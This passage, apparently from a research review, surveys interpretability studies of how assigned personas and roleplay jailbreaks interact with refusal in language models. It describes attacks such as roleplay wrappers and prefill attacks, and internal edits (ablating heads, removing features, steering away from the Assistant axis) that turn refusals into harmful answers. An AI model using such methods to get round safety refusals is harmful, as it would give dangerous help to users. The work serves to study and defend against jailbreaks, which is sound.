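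The jailbreak test used 1,100 prompts in 44 categories of harm. Pushing towards the Assistant mostly replaced harmful answers with harmless redirections. Pushing away from it increased the number of harmful answers only slightly, but the prompts already succeeded most of the time, so there was limited room for an increase.

Zhong and Li computed a version of the same axis in their two smaller models. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to it, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06. This fits the redirected answers, because moving a model towards the Assistant can change what it says without adding a refusal. Their compliant direction was also nearly perpendicular to the axis, with cosines of +0.10 and +0.13, so steering a model towards compliance is different from moving it away from the Assistant.

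Constant steering can damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation strays too far:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the threshold. If h scores 2 along the axis and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the score to 5. If h scores 7, nothing changes. Despite its name, the cap is a floor on how Assistant-like an activation can be. The researchers set τ close to the average score of the default Assistant's answers.

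Capping worked best in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in these two models, but the researchers chose the settings by comparing results on the same evaluations, so the effect might be smaller on new jailbreaks. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

A model's distance from the Assistant only moderately predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns in which a model took a role and answered an unrelated question, then followed each with harmful questions. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second (r = 0.39 to 0.52, or about 15% to 27% of the variation). An angel and a demon were similarly far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Activations near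 the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful answers possible, and the new character's traits then matter a great deal.

In one conversation with Qwen, the opening message cast the model as a broker of inside information, and it consistently answered unethical questions. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the model's activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This would be expected if the persona and refusal compete, though it is only one example.

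Other work gives some support for the link between personas and harmful answers. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model fine-tuned to have an evil character. Successful jailbreaks that matched the character raised the model's activations along an "evil" direction, while failed direct requests left them near the usual level. But the paper averages activations over the response, so the increase may partly reflect the harmful text itself rather than what led the model to write it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) moved a model between Assistant and roleplay personas by steering individual sparse features on prompts that assign a persona. Some of these features also seem to separate the Assistant from ordinary storytelling, so they may not be specific to assigned characters.

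An axis measured in English may also work less well in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a similar Assistant direction in different languages. Its cosine similarity with the English direction was 0.918 for languages with plentiful training text and 0.713 for those with little. The direction was also half as long in languages with little training text, so a threshold set on English conversations could be wrong for them.

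### Recognising the risk and answering anyway

Qin and colleagues found roleplay cases in which a model noted the risk in its written reasoning and complied anyway. In these cases, the model had not mistaken the request for harmless, at least by the time it wrote the reasoning.

Both competition and a late gate can explain this. An interrupted relay fits less easily, because a written remark about the risk means information about harm got past the start of the response. The relay could still have been interrupted if attention heads read from the request again while the model was writing, or if noticing a risk and starting to refuse depend on different signals. Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal makes the second possibility plausible.

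A wrapper can also give the user a persona. *Who's asking?* (2024) studied how a model's picture of the user affects refusal, using a technique that translates activations into words. Some user personas led the model to interpret dangerous requests more charitably. In the shed example, the person asking is a television director, whose question may seem innocent. If so, the persona changes how the model interprets the request, before there is any refusal to outweigh or block.

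If the persona and refusal compete, safety training should also weaken the persona. *Too Good to be Bad* (2026) found that models play characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral. The models struggled most with traits such as deceit and manipulation, often replacing them with superficial aggression, and highly safety-trained models did particularly badly. This would not be expected if the persona only gated refusal. But the evidence is behavioural, and the models might simply lack practice at playing convincing villains.

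### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The three accounts make different predictions about a request that a model refuses on its own and answers inside a roleplay wrapper.

| Test with the wrapper in place | Competition | Late gate | Interrupted relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the refusal signal at the assistant-start tokens in the middle layers | Close to normal | Close to normal | Weak |
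| Remove the persona direction in the late layers | Refusal returns if the character was the stronger push | Refusal returns | Little change |
| Strengthen the refusal signal in the middle layers | Refusal returns if the push is strong enough | Little change | Refusal returns |

Chowdhury and colleagues have partly run the first and last tests. Their main scores for Llama-3.1-8B come from layers 24 to 31, after the window in which Zhong and Li restored refusal. A gate in that window and an interrupted relay could both leave a faint signal in these later layers, so the scores don't distinguish them. The repair edits are more informative because they worked best in the middle of the network, where a late gate should have blocked many of them. This is evidence against a late gate for those wrappers, but the persona was their least influential segment, so the result may apply more to scenarios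 and response instructions than to characters.

The second test matters most for personas, but the existing versions have weaknesses. Zhong and Li removed a direction they had added themselves. Bosco and Srinivasan suppressed one that came from a real wrapper, but did not first check how much of the normal refusal signal remained.

A better experiment could use Llama-3.1-8B, which all three teams studied. It would start with wrapped requests that the model answers, each written with and without the persona segment. Researchers could find the persona direction by comparing the burglar with a character of similar tone and length who would decline, such as a retired police officer. They would then remove the part of this direction that lies along refusal, because otherwise removing the persona direction would automatically add refusal back.

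They would remove the remaining direction at one layer after another, measuring the refusal signal before and after each edit, and use random directions of matched effect size at the same layers as controls. They would score complete answers for harmful help, to catch disclaimers followed by compliance, and test harmless versions of the same prompts to see whether the edited model refuses everything. If the removal restored refusal just as well in the version without the persona segment, the direction would not be specific to the assigned character. If it worked only in the version with the persona, and only in late layers where the refusal signal was still strong, the result would be much stronger evidence for a gate than any so far.

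## How do models process an assigned persona when no refusal is involved?

A roleplay jailbreak changes a model's character and its refusals at the same time, so it is hard to tell which internal changes come from the persona. Harmless tasks avoid this problem. Researchers have assigned personas to models that were answering exam questions, giving advice or stating facts, and have looked for the components that respond to the persona. Their results are hard to combine, partly because the studies use "persona" in three senses.

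A label is a word or short phrase for who the model is, such as "a good student". A trait is a way of behaving that many people could share, such as joking or flattery. A character is a particular individual with a past, opinions and a manner of speaking, such as Charles Darwin. In the shed example, "burglar" is a label, the retired burglar's readiness to share burglary techniques is a trait, and his long career and television job make up a character. Lu and colleagues kept roles and traits apart when they mapped personas, using a separate set of vectors for 240 traits.

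### One word in the system message

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and university subjects. They used the system message to tell the model it was some kind of student, changing only the word that described the student between prompts. The 16 words included "good", "dumb", "Asian" and "Yellow".

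On average, the model gave the correct answer a probability only 0.0027 lower when the word was negative than when it was positive. The "good student" got 7,106 questions right and the "bad student" 7,079, about half in both cases. Changing "good" to "bad" turned 272 right answers wrong and 245 wrong answers right, for a total of 517 changed results. Changing "dumb" to "bad", which mean much the same thing for a student, changed almost as many (492). The model was probably nearly undecided on many of these questions, so any small change could alter its answer.

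For ten pairs of prompts, Poonia and Jain kept the questions that the model got right under one label and wrong under the other, which left between 71 and 300 per pair. They copied activations from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, and scored each patch as

score = (change in the correct answer's logit) − (average change in the logits of all four answers)

If a patch raises the correct answer's logit by 0.6 and leaves the other three unchanged, the average change is 0.15 and the score is 0.45. Subtracting the average also gives a positive score to a component that only lowers the wrong answers' logits.

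MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects across the ten pairs. Patching the first MLP layer at only the label's token worked almost as well as patching it at every token. Only MLP layers near the end of the network affected the answer directly, so the early layers must act through later ones. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLP layers turn the label into a richer representation, which attention heads in the middle layers then use.

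Some of this follows from the design, because the prompts differ only at the label and every difference has to start there. The MLP result is still informative, because the patch kept the label's own starting vector and replaced only what the MLP layer added to it.

Poonia and Jain also found that the first MLP layer influences where later attention heads attend. Several heads in layers 9 to 13 gave extra attention to words for racial identities. When Poonia and Jain replaced the first MLP layer's output in an "Asian student" run with its output from a "good student" run, those heads attended much less to the racial label. The researchers did not hold the heads fixed to test whether the MLP layer's effect on the answer passes through them.

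Their conclusion about bias is weaker. Copying activations from the default "helpful assistant" prompt into the "Asian student" and "White student" prompts raised the score, and they infer that components in the student runs introduce a bias that hampers reasoning. But they selected questions that the model answered correctly with the default prompt and incorrectly with the student prompt, so a patch from the default prompt was likely to help. The model answered 227 other questions correctly with the "Asian student" prompt and incorrectly with the default, compared with 262 the other way round.

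The layer results were similar in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 18th MLP layer and the first attention layer also had large effects. The researchers do not explain these effects. They patched individual heads only in the smallest model.

### Three attention heads and six traits

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, studied six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist trait called "loser". Each trait has five pairs of system messages, one asking for the trait and the other for its absence or opposite. For humour, one message asks for jokes and puns and the other for straightforward, serious answers. The model answered 20 questions under every message. The trait vector is the difference-in-means direction between the two sets of answers, averaged over the words of each answer.

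The researchers calculated this vector before and after every attention and MLP layer and compared its direction across the network. The direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then changed little. Activations on 1,000 general questions did not turn sharply at the same layers, so the turn is probably not a general feature of how these models process text. When the researchers steered the output of one layer at a time, only steering the attention layer at the turn increased the trait substantially, except for hallucination in Qwen, where steering worked best at layer 19.

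To find the heads responsible, they scored each one as

contribution = (the head's part of the trait vector) · (the attention layer's whole trait vector)

The heads' contributions add up to the whole vector, so their scores add up to its squared length. If the whole vector is (3, 4) and one head contributes (2, 3), that head scores 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18 out of a total of 25. Heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen's layer 20 and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14 stood out for every trait. The researchers call them Style Modulation Heads.

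They then kept the system messages that ask for a trait and set the high-scoring heads to zero. Trait scores fell steeply, while zeroing random heads had little effect. Answers stayed coherent, and MMLU scores did not drop. But the researchers removed high-scoring heads from three layers in turn, so the steep fall is not evidence that the three heads in one layer produce the trait on their own.

The researchers' practical aim was to steer a model without ruining its answers. Strong steering of the residual stream made answers incoherent, and one attempt at humour ended in a long run of the word "like". MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even where the text was incoherent. This matters for work on refusal, where researchers often use such benchmarks to check that an edit did no general damage.

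Izawa and colleagues compared places to steer by the average trait score they could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For adding humour to Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7 and steering the residual stream after the MLP layer scored 17.8. Across 12 comparisons per model, which covered adding and suppressing each of the six traits, steering the heads worked best in 11 for Qwen and 9 for Llama.

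### Do these heads carry a persona or only a style?

The prompts in this experiment change the model's manner but never assign it a new character. A message that asks for humour starts by calling the model a humorous assistant, and its partner calls it a helpful assistant. The method also averages activations over the words of the answer. Once an answer contains a few jokes, activations on later words will partly reflect those jokes. A head with a high score might therefore help the model continue a style it has started and have little to do with reading the instruction.

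The model showed different traits when the researchers added different vectors to the same heads. These heads seem to carry instructions about manner in general to the answer, rather than store any one personality.

Traits that change what a model says, as well as how it says it, follow this pattern less closely. Hallucination in Qwen depended most on heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19. In Llama, steering the heads worked best except in three cases, all attempts to add evil, sycophancy or hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after the attention layer worked better. Adding these traits through the heads also sometimes damaged general knowledge and instruction following more than steering the residual stream did. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses involve more than style and draw on circuits that partly overlap with those for facts and instructions.

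A persona that makes a model answer a harmful request must also change the content of the response, so the evidence that a small part of the model processes the persona is weakest for the traits closest to a jailbreak. How localised the processing is may also depend on the model's size or architecture. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several attention layers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B.

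### Characters as sets of features

Murugan's 2025 workshop paper, *Persona Subgraphs*, used sparse features and attribution graphs to compare eight personas in Gemma-2-2B. The average Jaccard similarity between two personas was 21.3%, meaning that both personas used 21.3% of the features that at least one of them used. If two personas used the same number of features, this would be about a third of each persona's features. Each persona also had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of 26, and amplifying these features changed the model's output.

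Murugan reads this as circuit specialisation, with personas built on top of lower-level language processing. But the 21.3% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two harmless prompts on different subjects would also share only some of their features, even with the same persona. A chef and a lawyer use different words, so features this close to the output could reflect vocabulary as much as identity.

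*Many Are My Names* offers a better comparison because it gave Gemma-3-4B much the same everyday messages with and without a persona (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog). It also had the model write short stories about a character without telling it to take on that role. The study filtered out features that were rare, common to every setting or tied to the exact wording of the prompt, then steered the remaining features and sorted them by effect.

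Features that change tone made up 5% of the surviving features at layer 9, 21% at layer 17 and 18% at layer 22. Features that introduce a subject, such as animals or teaching, rose from 2% to 11% to 21% across the same layers. The model seems to set the persona's tone before it adds most of the subject matter.

The personas also kept much of the default Assistant. Of the surviving features, 30, 44 and 24 at the three layers were active both in the Assistant's answers and under assigned personas, while only 1, 7 and 4 were active in both the Assistant's answers and the stories. Steering four features at layer 9 made the model stop acting and comment on how it would play the part, or offer a list of options. Three of the four did this even after the model had replied in character. The model therefore seems to layer an assigned persona over the Assistant, and it can return to the Assistant.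 The researchers confirmed their main findings on Llama-3.1-8B.

### A preschool student who doesn't know the answer

In one example from Anthropic, a persona changed a model's answer by acting on something the model already does. Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no persona, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

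Kauvar used an attribution graph to trace the reply. Features for "preschool student" activated features for children of preschool age, although the prompt never mentioned age. These led to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also strengthened it. That feature was active for the graduate student too, who answered correctly, so it could not produce "I don't know" by itself. It was inactive when the question was the square root of 25, which the preschooler answered, and amplifying it on that question made the preschooler more likely to decline.

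In a separate test, Kauvar amplified a single child-related feature and asked the model its age. The model normally answers that it is an AI, but with the feature amplified it answered that it was five years old.

The persona strengthened an existing way of saying "I don't know", but only when the problem was hard. It did not erase the answer from the model. A persona jailbreak might work similarly, by weakening an existing path to refusal. But this evidence comes from one graph of one prompt, and the graph does not explain attention. Anthropic also presents its updates as preliminary results.

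### Where the persona text has its effect

Many jailbreak experiments edit activations at the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) tested how much of a persona is present there. The study compared four versions of each prompt in Gemma-2-2B and two small Qwen2.5 models. One version had a persona such as Warren Buffett or an engineer, one had a task such as writing a haiku, one had both, and one had a neutral persona and task. For an activation at a given layer and token, let P be the change from the persona and T the change from the task. If the way the two interact doesn't matter, P + T can replace the change that both make together.

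Xu replaced the real activation with the sum and used KL divergence to measure how much the next ten predictions changed. At the last prompt token in Gemma, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. The sum therefore appears to be a poor substitute at later layers. The low divergence at layer 6 is only weak evidence that the sum is a good substitute there, because after an edit to one token at an early layer, attention in the many remaining layers can retrieve the same information from the rest of the prompt.

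In a second test, Xu chose words to mark each persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer, and checked whether those words appeared in the answers to 24 prompts.

| Edit at the last prompt token, layer 14 | Answers with a persona word |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 24 |
| Activation replaced with the sum of the persona and task effects | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| None, but persona text deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 |

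Subtracting the persona effect did no more harm than replacing the activation with the sum, so this test can't show that the sum carries the persona, only that the persona's influence on the answer hardly depends on this one activation. Xu also tried the reverse, deleting the persona text and inserting the real activation from the full prompt, but this reduced the median KL divergence from the persona's answers only from 3.05 to 2.64. Inserting the calculated sum at up to nine layers did no better.

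Xu concludes that the model keeps attending to the persona text as it writes. If so, an edit at the assistant-start tokens would miss much of what a persona does, which might help explain why Chowdhury and colleagues' edits to those tokens did little to undo the effect of the persona segment. Xu did not identify the attention heads that carry information forward from the persona text.

### Why characters fade

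Models often slip out of an assigned character during a long conversation. The lay summary of *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a 2026 conference paper, describes role-playing as a three-step process in which the model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention and turns that intention into words. Models often slip when the requested character is present in their activations but too weak to overcome their default assistant-like behaviour. The paper's proposed remedy, strengthening the character signal while the model writes, made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved general reasoning.

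This is the same competition described in the account of persona jailbreaks, except that here researchers want the character to win instead of the Assistant. The summary gives no layers or heads, so it is unclear whether the steps correspond to the early MLP layers and middle attention layers in Poonia and Jain's experiment. The three steps are also general enough to describe how a model might follow almost any instruction about its answer.

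Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, found a case of drift that strength alone does not easily explain. An agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to treat Paul as somebody else because of a software fault. Whenever a session resumed, the software kept the conversation but stopped sending the system message that described Paul. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault after 1 to 15 automated status checks, and 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of failure. When the software sent Paul's description every time, none of 20 sessions did.

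The failures did not become more common with more checks, which suggests that the persona did not gradually fade. The content of the conversation mattered more. When the agent had a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul before the system message disappeared, it stayed in character in all 20 sessions.

The agents' outward behaviour was a poor guide to which identity they were using. After the user corrected them, 18 agents appeared to have recovered and chatted normally. When asked who was talking, none identified as Paul, compared with 15 of 17 agents whose persona had been present throughout. A model can therefore have a character's whole history in its context and still answer as its default self. The study is entirely behavioural, so it can't show what inside the model causes the difference.

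### Does the model believe what the character says?

A model might also adopt a character more deeply, so that the character's opinions change what it treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with 15 personas from the past, ten of them historical figures and five general types from a period.

For each persona, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a substance called the aether carries light, but would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. All the statements are false, so a difference between the two sets should come from the persona.

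They trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and scaled its output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also put a claim into the model's reply, asked the model whether it was sure, and recorded how often it defended the claim. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table shows the results for three kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
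|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training, a longer procedure for instilling a character | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment happens when a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as poor medical advice, starts to behave harmfully in general. The last row uses different claims, mostly about harmful subjects, and the shift shown there is for false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

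Fine-tuning on in-character answers made the model present itself as the persona 98.4% of the time but hardly changed the probe's output. With only a system message, the model did so 100% of the time, and Sturgeon and colleagues report that prompting also left its representation of truth largely unchanged. Similarly, when someone questioned the claim about the aether in the challenge test, the fine-tuned model stayed in character as Darwin but admitted that he was no physicist and should not have sounded so sure.

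The persona had a small, specific effect. The fine-tuned model defended 14.2% of the false claims its persona would have believed, compared with 0.5% of those the persona would have rejected. Claims the persona would have believed also scored higher on the probe than those it would have rejected, for all 15 personas and under both prompting and fine-tuning.

The probe may be responding to how plausible a statement sounds. Statements that educated people once believed tend to sound plausible, and they averaged 0.43 on the scale after fine-tuning, only slightly higher than before. Statements with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21).

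Based on this evidence, a model told to be a retired burglar would probably keep most of its picture of the world and mainly change what it says. That fits the finding that a harm signal often persists when a request is framed as roleplay. But judging whether a claim is true is different from judging whether a request is harmful, and the persona experiments contained no harmful requests.

### Label, trait and character compared

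*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike et al., 2025) examined personas defined by their values and beliefs. Across several pretrained models, it found large differences between these personas only in the final third of the layers. Conservatism and liberalism occupied fairly distinct regions of activation space, while moral nihilism and utilitarianism overlapped.

| Study | What the persona was | Where its effect appeared |
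|---|---|---|
| Poonia and Jain | A one-word label | MLP layers 1–3, then attention layers 9–11 of 16 |
| Izawa and colleagues | A trait, such as humour | Attention layer 20 of 28 in Qwen, 14 of 32 in Llama |
| *Many Are My Names* | A character, such as a janitor or a dog | Tone by the middle layer, subject matter mostly later |
| Xu | A named person or a profession | Spread over the persona text, which attention keeps using |
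| Cintas and colleagues | An ethical or political outlook | Final third of the layers |
| Murugan | Eight diverse personas | Layers 21–24 of 26 |

Together, the results suggest that early layers develop the meaning of the words that describe the persona, attention in the middle layers carries that meaning to the position where the model is generating text, and late layers hold the features most closely tied to particular words. Kauvar's preschool example follows the same order, from "student" to "child" to "I don't know". No one has yet tested all three stages causally in one model with one persona.

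Each study's design also limited which stage it could find. Poonia and Jain's prompts differed at a single token, so their search had to begin there and would tend to find early layers. Izawa and colleagues averaged over the words of the answer, so they could not have seen the model gather information from the system message. Characters such as a dog or a chef have their own subjects and vocabulary, which would produce many late features even if the model had represented who was speaking much earlier. Comparing two characters who talk about the same things, such as a strict and a lenient teacher, would help separate identity from vocabulary.

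The jailbreak studies also use "persona" in different senses. Zhong and Li's compliant direction is a trait, the Assistant Axis comes from a range of characters, and the four wrappers of Chowdhury and colleagues assign professional roles with a task attached. A head that carries humour in Llama-3.1-8B might not help make the same model answer as a military analyst.

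## Why do studies of the same model name different components?

Several teams have searched Llama-2-7b-chat for the attention heads behind refusal, and they point to different layers. In the earliest search, in 2023, researchers patched heads' outputs from runs on harmful requests into runs on harmless ones. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study of seven attacks, used direct logit attribution instead. The table compares four searches in this model with three in newer Llama models. All of these models have 32 layers with 32 heads each.

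| Model | Study | Method | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | The 2023 patching experiments | Copying outputs from harmful to harmless requests | Six heads in layers 5–10 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | He and colleagues | Direct logit attribution | Layer 21 head 14 for refusal, layer 26 head 4 for affirmation |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* | Tracing the refusal direction backwards | 20 heads that attacks suppress, mostly in layers 0–3, and 19 that attacks strengthen, mostly in layers 5–12 |
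| Llama-2-7b-chat | Deng and colleagues | Path patching | Layers 15–17 and 25–27 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* | Tracing the refusal direction backwards | 21 suppressed and 17 strengthened heads, in similar layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chowdhury and colleagues | Patching between roleplay prompts | Layer 15 heads 4, 5 and 7; layer 12 heads 4, 13 and 22 |
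| Llama-3.1-8B | Izawa and colleagues | Contribution to a trait vector | Layer 14 heads 24, 30 and 32 |

Differences in how studies number layers and heads explain little of the disagreement. He and colleagues count layers from 0, so the last layer of Llama 2 is layer 31. Yin and colleagues (*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*) and Chowdhury and colleagues also count from 0. Izawa and colleagues list a head 32 in Llama and a head 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 heads per layer, so they evidently count heads from 1. If they also count layers from 1, their layer 14 is Chowdhury and colleagues' layer 13, and the two lists still have no layer in common. The write-up of the 2023 experiments doesn't give its numbering convention, but a shift of one layer can't explain the gap between layer 10 and layer 21.

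A head number also means little outside its own model. In the 13-billion-parameter models, He and colleagues' method identifies heads in layers 31 and 37. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same layout but different weights, so layer 15 head 7 doesn't necessarily do the same job in both.

### What each method can detect

Direct logit attribution, which He and colleagues applied at the last token of the prompt, favours late layers because it misses heads that affect the output only through other heads.

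The 2023 experiments were biased toward earlier layers because the researchers tested individual heads only in layers 5 to 10, which supplied most of the signal at the template token they patched. By the late layers, attention heads have probably already copied the signal to other tokens, so changing it at the template token no longer matters.

Yin and colleagues began with the refusal direction at layer 14 of Llama 2, or layer 12 of Llama 3, and worked backwards. At each step, they converted the direction r for layer l into one for the layer before:

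r(l − 1) = Σ W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ r(l)

The sum covers all the heads in layer l. A head uses the matrix W_V to read information from earlier tokens and W_O to write its output. The raised T means the matrix is transposed, which runs the calculation in reverse. A head scores highly if its output lies along the direction the calculation assigns to it. The search starts at layer 14 and works backward, so it could not have found the heads in layers 21 and 26.

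The formula also ignores MLP layers, normalisation and where each head attends. As printed, it omits the residual stream's own route from one layer to the next, so the direction reaches layer 2 only by passing through a head in every layer from 14 down to 3. An early head's score therefore doesn't measure how strongly the head writes the refusal direction itself.

The better evidence for these heads comes from intervening on harmful requests without attack text. Suppressing eight heads brought the attack success rate to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2.

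The list of suppressed heads depends on the overlap threshold and on how heavily the researchers smoothed the distributions before comparing them. In Llama 2, smoothing 40% more heavily changed the list enough that only 70% of the heads on either the original or the new list appeared on both. The ranking of the heads hardly changed (rank correlation 0.997). Two teams could therefore agree closely about which heads respond most and still publish noticeably different lists.

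Token position also matters, because Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal signals at different tokens. The position can even change within a study. For three of their models, Chowdhury and colleagues included the tokens that close the user's message when they measured refusal transfer, but they edited components only at the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

The studies differ most in their prompts. The 2023 researchers changed only the object in one sentence, so the heads they found must respond to something about the object. Yin and colleagues looked for heads that behave differently when an attack succeeds. Chowdhury and colleagues patched between two roleplay prompts, and a head that responds to the scenario segment might do nothing unusual on a request without a scenario. Izawa and colleagues studied traits such as humour rather than refusals.

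The Llama 2 results could still describe parts of one process, in which early heads detect harm, middle heads carry that information to the end of the prompt and late heads turn it into words. But He and colleagues found that GCG and PAIR, two of the attacks in Yin and colleagues' study, left the late refusal head at almost exactly its normal level, which counts against the simplest version of this process. Suppressing the eight early heads and measuring whether the late head's contribution falls would test the idea directly.

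### Why removing one head can find nothing

Suppose that 12 heads each add 0.4 to the refusal score on the shed request, everything else subtracts 0.8, and the model refuses whenever the total is above zero. The total is 12 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 4.0. Removing one head lowers it to 3.6, or to only 3.88 if other heads make up 70% of the loss. The model refuses either way, so a researcher who counts refusals would record no effect for any of the 12 heads. Removing all 12 would lower the score to −0.8, and the model would answer.

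This may be why, in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ablating any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left refusal intact. Removing a whole attention layer in the middle of the network didn't reduce refusal either. Both edits changed the scores of the possible next words, but these changes didn't show up in the refusal count.

A single head can show an effect when the model is closer to changing its answer. In Chowdhury and colleagues' search on 32 roleplay requests, the best single head in layer 15 lowered harmful compliance by 46.9 percentage points, compared with 81.2 for the group of three heads.

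Backup components, like the spare name movers in GPT-2, add to the disagreement between studies because they can compensate when another component is removed. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found something similar among sparse features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful requests, they began with the features closest to the refusal direction and narrowed them to a set whose removal could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Across all requests, this gave 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

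In Llama, 77 of the 110 selected features were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. The full edit worked on roughly 600 requests in Llama and 280 in Gemma, if the paper's success rates are fractions of all 861 requests. Without the inactive features, it worked on only 372 and 103. Prakash and colleagues conclude that removing the active features turns on the inactive ones, which then help preserve refusal.

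But these silent features may not be a reserve safety mechanism. In Llama, 74% of them became active on template tokens after the edit, and about 97% of those did so at the first token of the text. Later tokens can't affect the first one, so without an edit its activation is the same for the shed request and for a request for a recipe. Features that switch on there are probably responding to the edit, not to harm in the request. They can still influence the answer. When the researchers strengthened them on harmless questions, Gemma described meditation as harmful or refused to discuss it, while Llama produced broken text containing the word "no".

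The same experiments show how two searches of one model can find different features that each control refusal. Prakash and colleagues looked for more features that interact with the first set. In Llama, removing only the new features produced harmful answers in 330 of 372 cases (89%), so a team that had found only those would also have reported that they control refusal. The two sets are connected, because removing the new features also greatly weakened the original ones. In Gemma, removing only the new features produced harmful answers in just 3% of cases.

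Sparse features are another source of disagreement. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values share only about 30% of their features.

### Edits that create the effect they measure

Patching along a single direction can activate a pathway that the model wasn't using. Suppose a component's activation has two entries. The first is 4 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on both, but raising it would make the model refuse. Copying the whole activation from a harmful run into a harmless one gives (4, 0), and the model still answers. Copying only the part along the direction (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and the model refuses.

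Suppose a researcher patches only along the direction (0.71, 0.71). The harmful activation scores about 2.8 along it and the harmless one scores 0, so the patch changes the harmless activation from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The model then refuses because the second entry is 2. The direction appears to carry the harm signal, although the model never used it that way. The patch copied a difference that no later part of the model reads into the second entry, which can trigger refusal but is normally inactive.

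Makelov and colleagues called this problem an interpretability illusion in 2023. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition also covers explanations that seem correct, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is partly about what should count as an illusion, but the example still suggests a useful check. A direction is suspect if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

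That check isn't conclusive, because other parts of the activation may have the opposite effect, as the remaining heads in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B seem to.

A difference-in-means direction avoids the problem in this example because the harmful and harmless averages differ by (4, 0), which is zero in the dormant entry. Directions found by optimisation, such as those of Wollschläger and colleagues, are more prone to the problem because the search favours any direction that changes the output. A difference-in-means direction can still push activations outside their normal range if a researcher adds too much of it.

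### A study in which the controls changed the conclusions

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a 2026 study by independent researcher Alex Kwon, mostly covers models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. It examines a prefill attack, which supplies the opening words of the model's reply, rather than a roleplay prompt. Kwon lists every control and its verdict, and about a third of the results did not fully pass.

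In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack reduced the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. It can't have hidden the harm in the request, because the model processes the request before the words the attack supplies. A probe that scores harm from 0 to 1 gave an average of 0.975 to the harmful requests the model answered and 0.055 to harmless ones.

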